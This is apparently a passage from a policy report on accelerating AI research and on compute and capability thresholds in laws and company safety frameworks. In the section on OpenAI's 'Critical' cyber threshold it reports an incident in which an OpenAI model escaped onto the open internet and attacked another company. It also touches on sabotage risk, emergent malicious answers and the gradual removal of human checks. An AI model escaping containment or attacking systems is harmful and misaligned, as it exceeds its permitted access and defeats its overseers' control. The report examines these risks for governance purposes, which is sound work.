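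Results for later models, some of them unreleased, became available in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single step at Mythos and no other change in pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, plotted the same data in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep fits quite well.

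Mythos Preview thus seems to have been a moderate jump in general ability and a very large one in writing attacks, which alarmed governments. Anyone who judged it by its general score could reasonably have called it the next small step. They would then have concluded from Premise 3 that it needed no more oversight than Opus 4.6.

### Tools that build the next model

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build their successors. Programmers have always used software to write software, and each stage of this automation resembles one more improvement in their tools. Anthropic says its staff first copied short pieces of code from a chatbot, then let AI agents edit whole files, and now use agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. If agents come to design and train the next model with little or no human work, that will be recursive self-improvement. The company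 says that it has not reached that stage and that reaching it is not inevitable.

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Such polls are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the staff survey it relied on showed little, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

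Anthropic's tests with a fixed goal are more convincing. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. In April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original code was, so Anthropic can't necessarily train its real models 52 times as fast.

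Models are weaker at deciding what to try. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of the previous November. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

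OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that a person worked, up from less than one before June. OpenAI said it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. But people still set the priorities, and they had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

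The work left to people limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI does half of a job in no time and people do the rest at their old pace, the job goes twice as fast. At 80% it goes five times as fast, at 98% fifty times and at 99% a hundred times. Going from 98% to 99% therefore doubles the speed, just as going from nothing to half does, though it looks like a minor improvement. Computing power and the time that experiments take would still limit the speed. Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where staff struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

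METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much the company's progress had sped up. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on tests, computing power and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate from Anthropic's index as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

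The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic's public account was also somewhat too reassuring. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the figure just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible.

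If METR's estimate is right, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, and a simplified version goes like this:

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If AI speeds up only the methods, doubling the total from two units to four means that methods must contribute three.
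2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power grows no faster than before, progress rises with the square root of the work, so three times the progress takes nine times the work.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so staying at the faster pace takes more work still.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates a speed-up of about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic staff had informally reported about twelve times. Cotra's estimate is very sensitive to the first figure. If progress has sped up by only 1.4 times, the first two steps give a little over three times the work instead of nine. Cotra also warns that the process could become self-reinforcing, and that extending the trend would bring superintelligence within a year. That would require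 the remaining bottlenecks to be overcome as well, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them.

The strongest evidence for scepticism about rapid AI progress comes from everyday work at AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons projected from test scores with OpenAI's and Google's published data on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data showed for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear answers, while real work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. METR's newer tests show a similar weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports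 that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

This is good evidence that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can replace a researcher for 27 hours. It is weaker evidence against the speed-up at Anthropic, since the data come from other companies, and staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. Much of AI research also consists of well-specified tasks. The evidence seems to best fit a real but uncertain speed-up, with people still choosing the direction.

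It is hard to say when better tools would become self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has started a project on this. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Looking at configurations is sensible because the same coding agent could fix bugs for an engineer who reads every change, or work in a group of agents that chooses experiments, trains a new model and approves the result. A company could move from the first setup to the second by dropping one human check at a time. People would probably miss the change unless they had a fixed baseline, such as a record of which decisions humans made at the start.

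## How do compute triggers work, and what do they miss?

A compute trigger gives a developer additional duties once a model's training compute passes a set threshold. The threshold stays the same from one model to the next, so a developer can't avoid it by increasing compute in small steps. The European Union, California and New York have written such thresholds into law. Their main weakness is that compute measures what went into a model, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of compute.

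### Estimating training compute

Before training a language model, developers break the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The compute for the main training run is then roughly:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more.

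Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's threshold of 10^26. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, was almost exactly this size.

Many newer models use a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network. For these models, the formula counts only the parameters each token uses. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

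Developers can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. If a company has 16,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% of that speed on average, training the 400-billion-parameter model would take about 65 days. The European Commission's guidelines accept either method and allow an error of 30%, which rarely matters when the thresholds in different laws are ten times apart.

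### What the laws say

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm across the EU, unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

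Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn (2026) explain in *Beyond FLOPs* that developers can argue that a particular model poses no systemic risk, and that the Commission can add models below the threshold if they are capable enough. The act treats successful rebuttals by developers as exceptional. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops, without a new act, but Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the law has no formula for doing so. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly.

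California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Developers of these models have transparency duties. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, called "large frontier developers" in the law, must also publish a company-wide framework for managing catastrophic risks (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). The state's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to assess whether the definition still fits the technology.

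New York's RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute, and some smaller models trained using them. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that a March 2026 amendment removed the cost test and the clause on smaller models, and adopted California's definition almost word for word. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 has the same transparency requirements as the New York and California laws and adds audits by outside firms, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

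| Rule | Training compute threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | In force since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI | Over 10^23 to notify; over 10^25 prohibited (10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | In force since January 2025 |
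| US executive order of 2023 | Over 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California, SB 1047 | Over 10^26 and $100 million; or fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 and over $10 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |

President Biden's 2023 order required companies only to report to the government. It also covered the owners of computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had fast enough connections between their chips. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office.

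SB 1047 changed several times before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. One version, according to a California Assembly analysis, would have let a new state body set the compute threshold from 2027 while keeping the $100 million cost test. Newsom objected in his veto message that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but lighter duties, so the threshold can hardly have been his main objection.

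### Whether small updates add up

Developers keep training their models after the main run. Fine-tuning trains a model further on chosen examples, while reinforcement learning has it attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to success. If a law counted the compute in each round separately, a developer could go far beyond the threshold through small updates.

California and New York both count the total compute used to train a model. Under the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, that total includes the first run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant changes the developer makes later. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and each update adds another 10^25. The fifth update takes the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and makes the model a frontier model, although each update used only a sixth as much compute as the original run. The EU's total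 also covers fine-tuning, and the Commission's guidelines treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model.

The computing power used to update a model is counted less reliably when different companies make the updates. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and another trains it further with 3 × 10^25. The total is above New York's threshold. But the act defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model, and neither company meets that definition, so neither would seem to have any duties under the act.

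Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If companies compared their work only with the model they had received, ten in a row could each add 30% and together multiply the compute almost fourteenfold without any of them reaching a third. Medical devices have the same problem when each new device is compared only with the one before it. For now the gap is mostly theoretical, since companies rarely use anywhere near that much compute to modify another company's model.

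None of these laws adds up compute across separate models either. A developer could train ten models from scratch with 9 × 10^25 operations each, and every one would stay below California's threshold.

### The case for counting compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is currently the most suitable measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve closer scrutiny. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues also favour compute in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. More compute generally produces more capable models, though capabilities sometimes jump unexpectedly.

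The best argument for compute triggers is probably timing. A developer has to plan a large training run months ahead and book the chips, so it can estimate the compute before training starts. Regulators can therefore learn about a model before anyone can test it, whereas they can't count its users until after release.

Compute is also fairly hard to hide. Cloud companies record how many chips each customer rents and for how long so they can bill for them, and a large training run uses a lot of electricity. Software can distinguish AI training from other computing with about 95% accuracy when customers cooperate, but Ansari says nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. A customer could also divide a run among several cloud companies. Chips that reliably count their own operations for regulators would take years to develop and more years to come into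 wide use.

Regulators currently rely on the figures that developers report, as Ansari notes. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after the SB 1047 veto, doubts that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. This is fairly convincing for a company with investors and employees who might expose the lie, but less so for a foreign government's laboratory.

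The same article argues that compute thresholds protect start-ups. Tests for dangerous abilities are slow and expensive, and without a way to choose which models to test, every developer would have to run them. A compute threshold limits the tests to companies that could afford a large training run. Since nearly all small models lack the most dangerous abilities, testing them all would mostly waste money.

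These arguments support using compute as a first filter. Heim and Koessler say that regulators should not choose safeguards based on compute alone, and Pistillo and colleagues want a procedure for updating the threshold. Under this approach, passing 10^26 operations would trigger tests, and the results would determine whether the developer had to restrict the model.

### More ability without more training compute

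A filter is useful only if dangerous models don't pass through it, and there are several ways they could.

**Falling compute requirements.** Better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, for language models, the requirement had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, an ability that first takes 10^26 FLOP would take less than 10^25 about 27 months later. The estimated halving time ranges from 5 to 14 months, so the drop could take 17 to 47 months.

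DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1's largest version on many tests with less than a tenth of the training compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe other efficient designs, such as Google DeepMind's Griffin, which performed about as well as comparable models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. They expect such designs to make the present thresholds obsolete. But the largest developers can also use efficient methods, and combine them with more compute. A fixed threshold can therefore still catch the first model with a new ability, but miss later models that need less compute to match it.

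In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues further trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from Google's Gemini. This took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or very roughly 10^19 FLOP. The resulting model outscored OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. Even including the model's original training, the total was only about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

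Competition mathematics is a narrow skill, and the small model was already good at it. Distillation also requires somebody to have trained the larger model first, so regulators may already know what abilities to look for. The clause that New York removed covered models distilled from a frontier model even if they had not passed 10^26 operations themselves, but only if their compute cost more than $5 million. It would have missed a 26-minute run like this one. It might also have been hard to apply, because so much text on the web is now written by AI that a developer may not know which models its data came from.

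The laws count reinforcement learning, but a small amount of it can have a large effect. DeepSeek trained its V3 model by rewarding it for correct final answers to problems. By the company's figures, the model's score on a difficult mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71%, while total chip time rose by about 4%. A regulator who knew only the total compute would have seen almost no change.

The formula based on parameters and training tokens can miss a large share of a model's training compute because it leaves out reinforcement learning. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on the initial training. The formula would therefore have counted only about half of the total.

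A finished model can often do better if it uses more computing to answer, either by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and picking the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU act, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary approach, and found that none attaches duties to this computing. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model gave a single quick answer might need only 10^24 if it used more computing to answer.

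Transformer suggests that regulators could count this computing too, but adding it to the training total would barely change the total. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a thousand attempts of 100,000 tokens each by the 400-billion-parameter model would take roughly 8 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold. Yet that many attempts may be enough to solve a problem that the model usually gets wrong. Regulators would need a separate threshold for use, or would have to test models with as much computing as a determined user could afford.

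Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for choosing which models to examine. Sara Hooker, whose work Ansari discusses, is more sceptical. She argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that a model trained with more compute isn't always riskier.

Compute thresholds can also cover large models that are harmless, and the EU lets developers argue that theirs is one of them. Specialised models are harder to deal with, because a model that only designs proteins may be dangerous at a thousandth of the usual compute. The 2023 order therefore set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological data. SB 53 covers only general-purpose models, so it excludes specialised biology models of any size.

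Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that developers may stop training just below a threshold and so release worse models. Banks similarly slowed their growth to stay under $50 billion in assets. But a leading AI company would fall far behind its competitors if it stayed below 10^26, and publishing a safety framework costs little compared with the training run. The incentive to stay below the threshold is probably stronger for smaller companies that are close to it.

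### Is 10^25 too low?

On 17 October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on X to a federal bill drafted by Anthropic that proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and said the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he argued that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He also said that large companies could easily pay to comply but smaller ones would struggle.

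He is right about the frontier. At four- to fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs go from 10^25 to 10^27 operations in about three years. California's threshold is also now about a tenth of the compute used in the largest runs.

He also has a point about start-ups. With the chips in the earlier example, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The same calculation gives $140 million for 10^26 and $1.4 billion for 10^27. These figures cover only the final training run, and companies usually spend much more on staff and experiments. But most AI start-ups build products on other companies' models instead of training large models from scratch, so a threshold for training compute need not affect them.

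The number of models above each threshold is rising quickly. Most leading developers no longer publish their compute, however, so outsiders must estimate it. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. Around the same time, it projected about 10 above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26.

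Anthropic has said little in public about this objection. In October its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered four criticisms of the draft bill, none of them about the compute threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces his answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Most of the criticism came from people who thought the bill was too weak, including Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called a threshold of 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall below it.

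One reply is that a law can keep a low compute threshold and still spare small companies, as SB 53 does by reserving its heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. Another is that the threshold can rise as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning calculated that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The largest run now stands at 10^27 operations, so that threshold would be 10^26.

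But if the threshold rises with the frontier, a model that needed scrutiny last year would escape it this year because somebody had trained a larger one, even if the model was just as dangerous as before. Transformer's article supports raising the threshold only if tests of models above it find nothing dangerous. By 2026 that condition no longer held for cyberattacks, because Claude Mythos Preview could often turn software flaws into working attacks.

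If the rough outside guess of 10^27 FLOP for Mythos Preview is right, and the compute needed to train a model with the same abilities keeps halving every eight months, it will fall below 10^26 FLOP by about the middle of 2028 and below 10^25 by late 2030. Defenders may have repaired much of the vulnerable software by then, but today's thresholds would no longer cover such a model, and a threshold that had risen with the frontier would have stopped covering it years earlier.

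## How do capability triggers work, and what do they miss?

A capability trigger gives a developer extra duties once tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, or fail to rule it out. It applies however little compute the developer used to train the model. Most of these triggers are in AI companies' own policies, so the company usually chooses the tests, judges the results and decides whether to change the rules.

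### One trigger from start to finish

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, because it could not rule out that Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons.

Anthropic first had to name the ability it was worried about. Its current trigger, in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. OpenAI's trigger depends on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, small increases in help from one model to the next add up.

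Developers can't ethically ask a novice to make a weapon, so they test models with substitutes, such as planning exercises and questions about laboratory problems. In one of Anthropic's trials, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts marked the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, while those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, about two and a half times higher. But each average had a margin of 13 points either way. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.

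Somebody then has to decide what score is too high, and nobody knows what score on a written plan corresponds to a real ability to make a weapon. Google DeepMind therefore sets an "alert threshold" on its tests, which a model should reach some time before it has the dangerous ability. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, and the company responded by testing more often and working on safeguards earlier.

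Anthropic's results were ambiguous, so the decision depended on where the burden of proof lay. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in May 2025, the company could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it also couldn't show that the model was far enough below. OpenAI reached a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied its stricter safeguards anyway. Both companies reversed the burden of proof in the continuity argument, under which a new model can be released unless someone shows that it is dangerous.

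The last step was to apply the safeguards. Anthropic uses separate AI systems called classifiers to read conversations and block dangerous ones. It also pays people who find ways round the classifiers, and protects the model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, the company narrowed its security standard so that the safeguards no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor change in its revision history, and argues in its policy document that weapons misuse was more likely to come through ordinary use of the model than through theft. That may well be right, but the company was still deciding what the standard required just before applying it for the first time.

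Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result.

### What changed in the company frameworks

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and first revised it in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company stopped rating risks as low or medium and kept only the High and Critical levels. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The revised framework applies these levels to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion this way, while Google DeepMind added harmful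 manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, chiefly if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or that all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic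 (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In a discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that Anthropic staff had presented the old policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to.

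Both companies' exceptions for competition bring back a form of the continuity argument. If a rival already offers a similar model, releasing another adds little to the total risk, and every competing company can make this argument. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. When the company justifies going ahead by comparing itself with rivals, its report must also give the absolute level of risk. Its board and a separate oversight trust must approve any such decision, though they have no control over rivals' models.

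### How critical is "Critical"?

An incident in the summer of 2026 raised questions about OpenAI's cyberattack threshold. OpenAI had rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. Then, in the words of Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an OpenAI model "escaped onto the open internet, and attacked another company" after exploiting a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's own code. Wildeford told Fortune (2026) that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

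The definition allows both readings. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things without much human help:

- find unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

One successful attack shows that a model can break into one system. People can disagree about whether that system was "hardened" and whether the attack shows anything about "many" systems.

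On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released and that had not taken part in the earlier attack. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules, and set up automated monitoring of everything the model did as an agent, including during training. Because the company asked whether it could rule the ability out, it could act without first settling what "many" meant.

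### When must a changed model be tested again?

Developers update models constantly, and full testing takes weeks of skilled work, so every framework needs a rule for which changes are big enough to require full testing. This rule is the part of a framework that most easily lets small changes through without scrutiny.

The first frameworks used numerical thresholds to decide when to test models again. Anthropic's called for new tests whenever effective compute rose fourfold, and at least every three months. (Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so doubling training efficiency counts the same as doubling compute.) OpenAI's first framework called for tests at every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase or every three months of further training.

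In October 2024 Anthropic extended its testing interval to six months of accumulated improvements. It had once finished its tests three days late, and said the shorter interval made teams put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. This is a fair point, since Anthropic also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it make several attempts. The revised rule still measured progress from the last fully tested model, which is important because smaller increases can add up. If effective compute tripled twice, the ninefold total would require new tests, though neither increase would have done so by itself.

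The current policy has no such number. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering the models it has released and some that only its staff use. Between reports, it must analyse a newly released model if it decides that the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Those analyses can appear in a system card, the document on tests and safeguards that usually accompanies a new model. The baseline can therefore rise with each release, so each model in a series could fall short of "significantly more capable".

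The regular reports limit how far this can go, but models can improve a lot between them. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found, the length of task a model can complete more than triples in six months. The information in a report can also be up to 30 days old when it is published.

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson explained that it was "not a frontier model", though the company was advertising it as considerably better than GPT-4o at programming. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, later argued that GPT-4.1 was no more intelligent than o3, which the company had tested and released the same week. If a stronger model is acceptably safe, a weaker one probably adds little danger. But that reasoning holds better for a model's capabilities than for its behaviour. Owain Evans, a researcher who studies unintended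 behaviour in AI, reported that GPT-4.1 gave malicious answers more often than GPT-4o after both were further trained on insecure computer code. OpenAI published some safety results for GPT-4.1 a month after its release.

The European Union has written a more careful version of the same reasoning into its Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer may treat a model more lightly if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, it need not bring in outside evaluators. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions for each kind of risk:

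1. The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of the relevant abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would raise the risk.

This resembles substantial equivalence for medical devices, but with a better baseline. A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, so a model that received the lighter treatment can't become the reference for the next one. This prevents long chains of predicates like those behind metal hips. As an exception, a model already on sale when the code appeared in July 2025 can also serve as a reference, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. Congress made a similar exception for the devices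 on sale in 1976. The exception matters less for AI, because models from early 2025 are now so far behind that few new ones would score as low.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but they define it differently. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI's Critical level includes making a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind asks whether AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past, or could replace, at a similar cost, any Google team that works on improving AI.

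OpenAI largely decides for itself whether the automated "research intern" it had by August 2026 is as useful as a mid-career engineer. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that in the system card for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked area with no outside evaluators, and that OpenAI never defined the safeguards a Critical model would need.

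Anthropic has published the most about how it judges its threshold, and has also rewritten it most often:

| Date | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, or dramatically accelerating progress |
| March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate thresholds |
| February 2026 | Entry-level threshold dropped; AI must replace or dramatically accelerate large, top-tier research teams |
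| April 2026 | "Dramatic" means doubling the pace of progress in capability, not doubling researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | No crossing if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be much slower without AI |

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, as in the current policy's example, doubling the pace means 81-fold growth in a year (9 × 9). In 2024 Anthropic had estimated past growth at about 35-fold a year, which would have put the threshold at over a thousandfold. The same wording can therefore set very different thresholds, depending on the baseline growth rate.

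The April version was clearer because bottlenecks prevent a doubling of researchers' output from doubling progress. The July version is more debatable. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI brought it back to normal, AI would be responsible for half of all progress, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue without accelerating, and that the threshold is meant to detect dramatic recursive self-improvement.

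The February change is harder to defend. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later the company removed the threshold, replacing an early warning with a later one. It did not simply escape its duties, since it had already begun publishing reports on sabotage risk for its strongest models without waiting for them to cross the threshold. But in its current policy, Anthropic suggests that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

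Anthropic may soon have crossed even the later threshold, a speed-up by a factor of two, although its August 2026 report put the figure below that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that by METR's calculation the figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold. The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. On 6 November Cotra concluded from METR's work that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

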